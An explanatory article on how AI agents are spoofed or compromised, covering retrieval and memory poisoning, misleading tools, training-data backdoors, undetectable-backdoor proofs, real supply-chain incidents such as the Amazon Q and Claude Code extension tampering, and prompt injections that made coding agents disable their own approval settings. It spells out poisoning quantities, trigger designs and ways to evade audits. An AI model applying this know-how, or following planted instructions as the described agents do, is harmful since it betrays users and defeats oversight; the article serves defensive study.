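Many agents answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program picks the few passages in a large collection that best match the question, and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. Research on poisoning these collections began with *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which reached an attack success rate of 90% by adding five false texts per target question to a database of millions of texts. A large database offers little protection, because the model reads only the passages that the search returns.

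The few passages an agent retrieves can still include true ones. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the PoisonedRAG attack works only when the retrieved passages include more false texts than texts with the correct answer. If so, poisoning would be hardest on subjects that many accurate documents cover. Later experiments suggest that much less false text can mislead an agent.

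Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, put software between agents and their tools that could change what the tools returned. They ran about 11,000 tasks on five agents. In one set of tasks, the agent had to decide whether a claim was true or false after a search returned ten passages. The researchers made one, three or five of the passages false and measured the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to decide.

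The agents' verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, so the first false passage caused most of the increase. A median of ten position readings would barely move if one were false, but these agents did not combine the passages in anything like that way. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since some of the nine genuine passages may not have addressed the claim.

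False passages written like a neutral news report produced wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal, citation-heavy prose and 36.9% for rumor. A check for suspicious wording would therefore do worst against the news style, which was the most effective.

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest"), compared with 6.8% when it was confident. But the percentages for each agent imply only about ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

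### Fabricated links

In the other set of tasks, agents had to review the literature on a topic by searching for papers and following their references. The researchers added fake papers to a collection of 9,878 real ones. The fake papers cited each other in a loop, so an agent that followed their references would return to where it started. This attack can waste an agent's effort even if it believes nothing false about the topic.

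| Agent | Wrong verdicts, no attack | One false passage in ten | Three in ten | Five in ten | Runs that reached the fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
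| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 59.1% |

Once agents reached the fake papers, they spent about 55% of their paper lookups on them. Llama 3 rarely reached the fake papers, but it also hardly used its tools. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it reached the fake papers in 7 of those 8.

Resistance to false content did not predict resistance to fabricated links. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict which false-content attacks would succeed, then applied it to the link attacks, where its AUROC was 0.55. A model trained on the link attacks and applied to the false-content attacks reached 0.58. Both are close to chance (0.5), which suggests that the features that make a false passage persuasive differ from those that draw an agent into a loop. Testing an agent only on false passages therefore doesn't show whether it will cope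 with false links.

Zhan and colleagues also say that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but their table doesn't support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest wrong verdicts when given five false passages, and only Llama 3 was less likely to reach the fake papers. Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Five agents are too few to establish a correlation in either direction.

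These models date from 2024. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on five newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 100 tasks of each kind per model. When five of every ten passages were false, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for the older group. They still reached the fake papers in 72.7% of runs, though they wasted less effort there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false content best, but was still wrong in 26.3% of its verdicts.

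Two simple defenses made the attacks less successful, but they also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. One was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other was a prompt telling the agent to scrutinize tool results. The filter cut the success rate of false content from 41% to 22%, and the prompt cut it to 14%. Both stopped the link attacks completely. But with no attacker present, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and to 54% with the prompt. A company would probably turn off a defense that made its agent fail at about half of its tasks.

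### When a lying tool is worse than no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a false source does worse than an agent with no source at all. They ran the same agent, with the same prompt and tools, under three conditions in which the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. In the no-evidence condition, the agent could still call the tool but had to rely on what its model already knew.

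| Agent and task | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions that need several documents (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, same kind of question (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact checking (accuracy) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic problems with a calculator (accuracy) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every row, F1 was much lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence.

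These figures allow a rough calculation of how often a tool has to mislead before the agent is better off without it. Let p be the share of tasks on which the tool misleads throughout. The average score with the tool is then (1 − p) × (faithful score) + p × (misleading score), and it equals the score without evidence when

p = (faithful − none) / (faithful − misleading)

For Qwen2.5-7B on the document questions, this gives (44.8 − 22.3) / (44.8 − 4.7), or about 56%. For GPT-4o, it gives about 21%. The stronger model should stop using a doubtful tool sooner because it can answer more of the questions without the tool and so gains less from it.

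An invoice agent, by contrast, can't get a supplier's new account number from its model's training, so without evidence it would fail every time. By this formula, it should therefore use even a very unreliable source. But F1 scores a wrong answer and a missing answer both as zero, whereas paying a thief is much worse than leaving an invoice unpaid for a day.

In the document tests, the researchers replaced each search result with paragraphs from other pages that did not contain the requested evidence, so the misleading evidence was mostly not false. GPT-4o averaged 7.81 of a maximum 8 steps under this condition, so in many cases it probably ran out of steps instead of reaching a false conclusion. The calculator test came closer to giving the agent false information, because the calculator's answers were off by roughly 10% and repeating a calculation gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell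 from 83% to 14%, even though the model could solve 52% of the problems without help.

The harm depends on whether the agent keeps receiving misleading evidence. When only the first search result was wrong and the rest were genuine, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on the document questions, well above its 22.3 with no evidence. An attacker may therefore do little lasting damage by controlling one web page among many, but can keep the agent from recovering by controlling the search tool.

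### What happens when the agent becomes suspicious

Zhang and colleagues tried warning the agent in its prompt that tool results might be unreliable. When 30%, 50% or 70% of results contained misleading evidence, the warning raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 F1 points across two models, a small gain compared with the 40 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost when all its evidence was misleading. The agents often expressed doubt without acting on it. For Qwen2.5-7B, more cautious wording in the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery.

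The researchers also tested software outside the model that ran each search twice and accepted the result only if the two answers shared at least half their words. This check let through no misleading results in tests on Qwen2.5-7B, but at 70% misleading evidence it raised that model's score by only 5.9 points, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8. Rejecting a bad result leaves the agent with only the information it already has, which wasn't enough for many questions. Similarly, the drone that turned back from a false satellite signal still had to find its way home.

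The check also faced an easy case, because it drew the two results independently and the misleading ones therefore tended to disagree. An attacker who controls a tool can return the same false answer twice, as the faulty calculator did, and the two answers will then match.

Developers connect models to outside sources because a model that answers from memory sometimes invents things, and an agent that defers to its sources invents less. But this deference also makes a false source more dangerous, a dilemma that Zhan and colleagues call the "Grounding Paradox". They suggest training that rewards appropriate skepticism toward tool results. However, an agent that doubts everything loses the benefit of having sources, so agents need some way to tell which sources to doubt.

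### What limits a lie told in text?

A navigation system can use physics to detect a false position, because one that moves too fast will conflict with the motion sensor readings. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, argues that text offers no similar check because "semantic observations have no physics." This slightly overstates the contrast, since an attacker who shifts the false position slowly can get past the motion sensors too. But an agent reading a web page has no comparable sensor to check it against.

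The closest substitute is agreement between independent sources. How much a document should change an agent's mind depends on how much more likely the document would be if its claim were true:

odds after reading = odds before × P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false)

Suppose a certain kind of web page is three times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. Five such pages by independent writers would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 3⁵, or 243. If one person wrote the first page and the other four copied it, the five pages would multiply the odds by only 3. If that person would have written it whether or not it was true, the pages would not change the odds.

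Models don't reliably make this distinction. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that when documents conflict, models prefer some kinds of sources over others, but repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse that preference. Their correction reduced this bias toward repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences, but it doesn't detect whether two differently worded pages have the same author.

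Agents also fail to check whether sources agree when doing so would help. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles about people and events that no model could know from training. Several independent articles supported each true claim, while a false one typically appeared in a single article. The study then placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it was free to keep searching. It made an average of 6.61 tool calls, hardly more than the 6.45 it made without the false article. The agents stayed confident in their wrong answers.

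People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They were a small group tested in only one of the worlds, and they knew the world was invented, which may have made them more careful. But their scores show that the evidence needed to reject the false article was available. The scores show that comparing sources works against an attacker with one article, but not whether it works against an attacker with several. The fake papers in Zhan and colleagues' experiment cited each other, so an agent that counts citations as support would find plenty of support for them.

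Existing text about a subject may limit the effect of lies in another way. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. One likely reason is that nobody else had written about the made-up concept, so no other page competed with the false ones or contradicted them. Nobody else had written about the hot dog championship either, or about bixonimania, an invented disease that Microsoft's Copilot called "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. If this explanation is right, agents are most exposed to lies about obscure subjects, where a model's own knowledge is also least useful.

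Digital signatures can help an agent establish who wrote a document, but not whether it is true. A thief who has broken into a supplier's email account can send a correctly signed message with a false bank account number.

Some tool results can be checked against fixed rules. A second program can redo a calculator's arithmetic, and the lines of an invoice have to add up to its total. If an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, the company can compare it with its own records of past payments and call the supplier on a number it already has. These checks work only if the attacker can't change those records. If the agent updates them from each email it accepts, then once it accepts a false email, the next false invoice will match the records.

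## What changes when the agent's weights or code have been altered?

Once an attacker has altered the invoice agent's weights or code, the agent can read a genuine invoice with the right account number and still send the money elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need to send it a false email, and checking the invoice more carefully won't help, because nothing in it is false.

### Where an attacker can alter an agent

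An attacker can reach an agent's weights or code at several points:

- the training data, where planted examples change what the model learns;
- a model that the agent's developer downloads, which may be a doctored copy of a popular one;
- the stored weights, which are files that an intruder can overwrite;
- the weights in memory, which can change while the program runs even though the files stay the same;
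- the software around the model, including packages by other developers that it depends on.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes poisoned training data as the main threat to the most advanced models. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. In a 2025 case described in the report, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails.

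### Backdoors and always-active changes

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, defines this with a rule V that gives 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. For an agent with policy π_θ, the backdoored policy is

π_θ′(o) = π_θ(o) if V(o) = 0

π_θ′(o) = π_attack(o) if V(o) = 1

where π_attack is whatever the attacker wants the agent to do. Kaneko's own definition has the model give one fixed output when the trigger is present, but an agent could switch to a whole policy, such as sending every payment to the attacker.

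Real backdoors fit this definition only approximately, so Kaneko allows two error rates, both of which must be low: how often the backdoor fails when the trigger is present, and how often it fires when the trigger is absent. A model that always does what the attacker wants has an attack success rate of 100%, but it has no backdoor because it never behaves normally.

The trigger may be a word, a writing style or a topic. If it appears in one ordinary input in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

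Other alterations are always active. For example, a single flight on a true signal exposed the drone whose software moved every destination 500 meters south. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model with a built-in political bias, which they consider the least worrying case because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They worry more about secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. They thought current models lacked the awareness and independence for this but might soon gain them. A secretly loyal model could also wait for a good moment to act, which might make it as hard to catch in testing as a backdoor.

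### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who posts hostile text on the web controls only a tiny part of a large model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

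Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. With 250 documents the attack worked at every model size, but with 100 it did not.

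The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model it was 0.0035%. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack succeeded for a given number of poisoned examples.

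A backdoor that makes an agent pay a thief only in certain circumstances might need more examples than one that makes it write gibberish, which is a simpler behavior. The largest of these models is also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, though Sleeper Agents found that some backdoors survive safety training.

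### Clean data can make the poison stronger

Adding clean training data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

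The longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

The effect also appeared in other settings. The rates below are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Training data | Hidden behavior | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
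| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabeled images of digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Suppose its tendency to answer in German is 3a when the task is present, b when Michael is present, and 3a + b when both are. The factor of 3 means that the task registers more strongly than the name. The poisoned lists require

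3a + b = 1

Training tends to produce small weights, and the solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If Michael then asks for a short story, the task is absent, so the tendency is only 0.1. The clean lists contain the task without Michael or any link to German, which adds the requirement 3a = 0. Now a = 0 and b = 1, so Michael's name alone is enough to trigger the German.

This is a problem for anyone who checks training data one dataset at a time. A company could fine-tune a test model on a purchased dataset, see nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own clean examples. The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. The effect was weaker when they were unrelated or when there were too few poisoned examples. The result also fits with what Souly and colleagues found. For every harmful answer with the trigger, their fine-tuning data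 included a refusal without it, which is the kind of contrast Clarke and colleagues describe.

### Altered agent software

In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that works inside a code editor. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that customers received the code but a syntax error kept it from running.

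The added code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete files until the computer was in a "near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

This attack was a compromise, although it looks like prompt injection. The instructions came from the agent's own software, and a known-good copy of that software would not have contained them. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails would probably do little against such an attack, since a model normally has good reason to trust the software it runs in.

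A more recent case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of its editor extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that only people who installed or updated the extension from that marketplace during those hours needed to act. It also cites an Anthropic employee's statement that the company's official channels were unaffected.

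*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), an advisory from the security company Phorion, found that the extension set up lasting remote access to the user's computer. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that it also gathered information about the machine. Security engineers call this kind of remote access a backdoor too, but it doesn't involve a trigger in a model. The published accounts don't describe the agent making worse decisions. But the extension ran with the user's permissions, so the attacker might have been able to change the agent's settings or logs.

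### Checking hashes

The simplest way to look for tampering is to compare hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is a common hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. AWS published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0 so that customers could identify copies of it.

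A matching hash shows that a file is the expected one, but not that it is safe. Anyone who checked version 1.84.0 against Amazon's official release would have found a match, because Amazon itself had released the malicious code. A check against Anthropic's copy should have exposed the tampered Claude Code extension, because the attacker had changed only the copy in Cursor's marketplace.

Poisoned training data is like the Amazon case. The developer trains on the data and publishes the resulting weights with a correct hash, so the weights pass a hash check. A digital signature would prove who published the weights, but not that the training data was clean. A hash check on the stored file also can't detect later changes to the weights in memory.

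Some software doesn't carry out the check properly. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents locked each plugin to a reviewed version by its hash but never verified that the code they received matched that version.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

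Hashes don't help detect tampering when a model has also been changed for a legitimate reason. If a contractor fine-tunes a company's model to handle invoices, the hash will change whether or not the contractor also added a backdoor, so the company needs to know what the fine-tuning did.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to find out. One is to subtract the earlier weights from the new ones:

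ΔW = W_new − W_earlier

The auditor breaks the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights into its few strongest directions and works out which words each direction makes the model more likely to use. If the fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales when it sees a trigger, "whale" should rank near the top, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. Other methods compare the two models' internal activity or their output on ordinary text.

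The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights and tested the methods in 12 settings. In half of these, they had trained the model to leave as little trace as possible on text without the trigger. The best method compared weights, and its top ten words included one that revealed the backdoor in 11 of the 12 settings. Comparing outputs worked just as well on the ordinary backdoors but did badly on the ones trained to leave little trace. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from the weight comparison without changing the model's behavior. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion.

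These scores also overstate how well a real audit would do, because the researchers already knew the trigger word. They also searched the weights for the trigger, and the search often ranked it highly. But it ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model trained on the trigger with only normal answers. An auditor who finds a suspicious word this way still has to test whether it changes the model's behavior.

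All of these methods need a clean earlier version. If the original model's training data was poisoned, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other won't reveal it.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor with no earlier version of the model can try to find the trigger directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this with roughly 800 backdoored models, based on six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, while others made it write negatively about a subject or label unsafe prompts as safe. In this benchmark, the auditor has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean copy to compare with.

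Trial and error worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This is much easier than a real search because the researchers had put the trigger in the list. An auditor could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but a trigger of two tokens drawn from 24,000 has 576 million possibilities. Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that don't need the trigger in advance. These use the model's gradients to build a string step by step until the model misbehaves. They never found the trigger, only jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

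Jailbreaks also make the ranking less reliable. In one model that should have refused harmful requests, so many other strings worked that the real trigger ranked only 345th. In another, which labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's top rank meant little. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how each string affected the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse or show another behavior. Filtering by this measure removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

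Backdoors triggered by a phrase's meaning can be easier to find by accident. One trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could therefore notice such a backdoor without guessing the exact phrase.

### Backdoors that no test can detect

Better search methods may find more triggers, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

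They consider a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm returns a model h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application x and make a slightly different application x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where +1 means approve and −1 means reject. The firm could then sell approvals to people who change a few digits in the amount they ask for. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model.

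The first theorem covers a bank that can only send applications to the model and read the answers. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A dishonest trainer can then add such a backdoor to any model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even if the bank could also query the original model, it could not find an application on which the two disagree. Someone who read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

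The second theorem covers a bank that can inspect every weight and all the training data. It is stronger but applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple kind of network under a different assumption. Neither result covers the large language models that run today's agents, whose weights start out random but then go through long training.

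Several defenses remain possible:

- The bank can require proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure, provided it also makes sure that the random numbers were really random. This works if the bank chose the procedure and the firm only supplied the computers, but it is much harder if the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise.
- The bank can add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers, so that a tiny change no longer flips the decision. It has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and more noise makes the model less accurate.
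- If the bank has a known-good copy, it can compare the files instead of the answers, or run a suspicious application through both models after an attack.

Further training is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko proved that a backdoor can't have this kind of cryptographic protection if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if training on those examples teaches the model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

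Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the problem in ToxScreen was finding even one. Logs from an earlier attack might contain some.

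### What an altered agent's word is worth

An attacker who can change what an agent does can also change how it judges its own work. Some of the ToxScreen models labeled prompts as safe or unsafe. With the strongest backdoor, the 70-billion-weight model labeled 96% of unsafe prompts as safe when the trigger was present and 8% when it was absent. An agent that used this model to screen its inputs would let the attacker's unsafe requests through but still block most unsafe requests from everyone else, so its record would look good.

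The same problem applies if someone asks the agent whether it has been compromised. Suppose altered agents admit it 30% of the time and intact agents wrongly say they are altered 1% of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds that the agent is altered by 30, but a denial multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, so it is only weak evidence that the agent is intact. Asking is still worthwhile, since Hughes and colleagues mention research in which some altered models admitted to it under the right questioning. But an attacker who expects the question can train the model to deny being altered.

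A spoofed agent can often help the investigation. If the invoice agent is intact, it can usually point to the email that gave it the false account number. An altered agent might point to an email that never existed, so the investigator should get the emails from the mail server.

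## When does a false input turn into a lasting compromise?

An attacker can sometimes change an agent's files without having access to them. A false observation can be enough if the agent, or the people who train it, save it and use it again. The invoice agent might copy a thief's account number into its notes, or its owner might train the next model on a record of its work.

How long a false input's effect lasts depends on where the input ends up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists persistence as a property of each attack, and persistence is a useful way to sort them.

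| Where the false input ends up | When the effect stops | Spoofing or compromise? |
|---|---|---|
| One response | When the response is finished | Spoofing |
| The context of one session | When the session ends | Spoofing |
| Stored memory | When someone deletes the entry and anything derived from it | Spoofing |
| A configuration file | When someone restores the file | Compromise |
| The weights | When someone replaces the weights | Compromise |

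Context is the text that the model receives at each step, including what it read earlier in the session. Poisoned memory is spoofing because a memory entry is also text that an intact model reads, and a known-good copy given the same entries would act the same way. Settings control the agent's software, so they count as part of its code. The distinction between memory and settings is not always clear, since some agents keep memories and standing instructions in the same kind of file.

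### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save notes about their users and consult them in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this with two equations:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

At the start of session t, the agent searches its memory M_{t−1} for entries relevant to the new task x_t and adds the result, c_t, to its context. When the session ends, it uses τ_t, the record of what it observed and did, to update its memory to M_t. A false observation in session 5 is part of τ_5, so it can enter M_5 and be retrieved in any later session.

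The agent also builds each version of its memory on the last. Suppose it pays a thief in session 6 and notes that the payment went through. Deleting the original false entry then leaves the payment note, which makes the thief's account look established. The safest repair is to restore M_4, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested such attacks on six models. They hid text in a document to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to an outside address. They then tested the effect of false memories in new sessions, without the document. These are the results for memories meant to change what the agent does:

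| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it for a related task | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

For the last two columns, the researchers planted the memories themselves so they could also test models that rarely stored one. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance came from the first step. Once a false memory was in its context, the model acted on it 60% of the time. With all the steps combined, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

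The topic of the task worked much like a backdoor's trigger. For unrelated tasks, the memory search returned the false entry only 13% to 18% of the time, so a tester who asked about other subjects would probably miss it. *Agents of Chaos* likewise groups memory entries with backdoored models as things that can stay dormant until a particular prompt or context comes up. But a memory entry is readable text, so its owner can find it by reading the memory, whereas nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights.

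Telling GPT-5.5 not to form memories from outside documents hardly helped. It still stored 94.6% of false memories about the user's preferences and similar matters, compared with 99.8% without the instruction. An automatically optimized prompt cut this to 1.2%, but an attack redesigned against that prompt raised it to 15.2%. On Kimi K2.6, the redesigned attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

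*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defenses that check memories before saving them are much less effective against attacks subtler than a single corrupted entry.

Businesses already try to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that people received by email. Such links often sit behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary company websites. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The request arrives as if the user had typed it, so training an assistant to distrust web pages might not help.

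Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce the reported behavior. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, but a user has to suspect a problem before looking for one.

### Agents that change their own settings

Coding agents write files as part of their job, and some files on a developer's computer control the agent. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could change files in a project without asking the developer, including one with a setting that turned off all requests for approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by a researcher who found the flaw, shows that text planted in a source file or web page could make the agent change this setting and then run commands on the developer's computer without asking. The researcher reported the flaw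 on June 29, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed it that August.

The code editor Cursor had a similar flaw, which the security company Aim Labs discovered, according to SecurityWeek. Cursor's agent needed approval to edit an existing settings file but not to create a new one, so planted text could lead it to create a file that ran an attacker's code. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), says version 1.3.9 fixed it and lists no known exploitation as of August 2025.

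The Copilot attack begins as spoofing and becomes compromise when the agent saves the changed settings file. Until then, a known-good copy that read the same text would probably do the same thing. Afterward, a known-good copy with the original settings would ask before running a command, but the altered agent would not. Closing the session removes the planted text but leaves the new setting in place. Reinstalling the program might not help, because the settings file was in the project folder, and a hash check on the program alone would not detect the change.

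*OpenClaw or Open Door?* (Underhill, February 2026) reported that researchers at Zenity had used planted text to gain lasting control of OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, without exploiting a software flaw. Such attacks are harder to fix because there is no faulty code to correct. Better models offer only limited protection. According to The Stack, a GitHub researcher found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to test attacks on Copilot but could still trick it reliably.

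### How a web page can end up in the weights

Developers often train a cheap model, the student, on recordings of a stronger one, the teacher. These recordings, or traces, pair each of the teacher's observations with the action it took next, and the student learns to produce that action from that observation. If an attacker uses a web page to trick the teacher into sending them data, that observation and action can end up in the training data. The student then learns to follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker has changed only a web page, and the teacher is intact, but the student's weights are not what its developer intended.

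*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment poisoning and compares it with two better-known attacks: supplying poisoned traces directly, and publishing a backdoored model for others to fine-tune.

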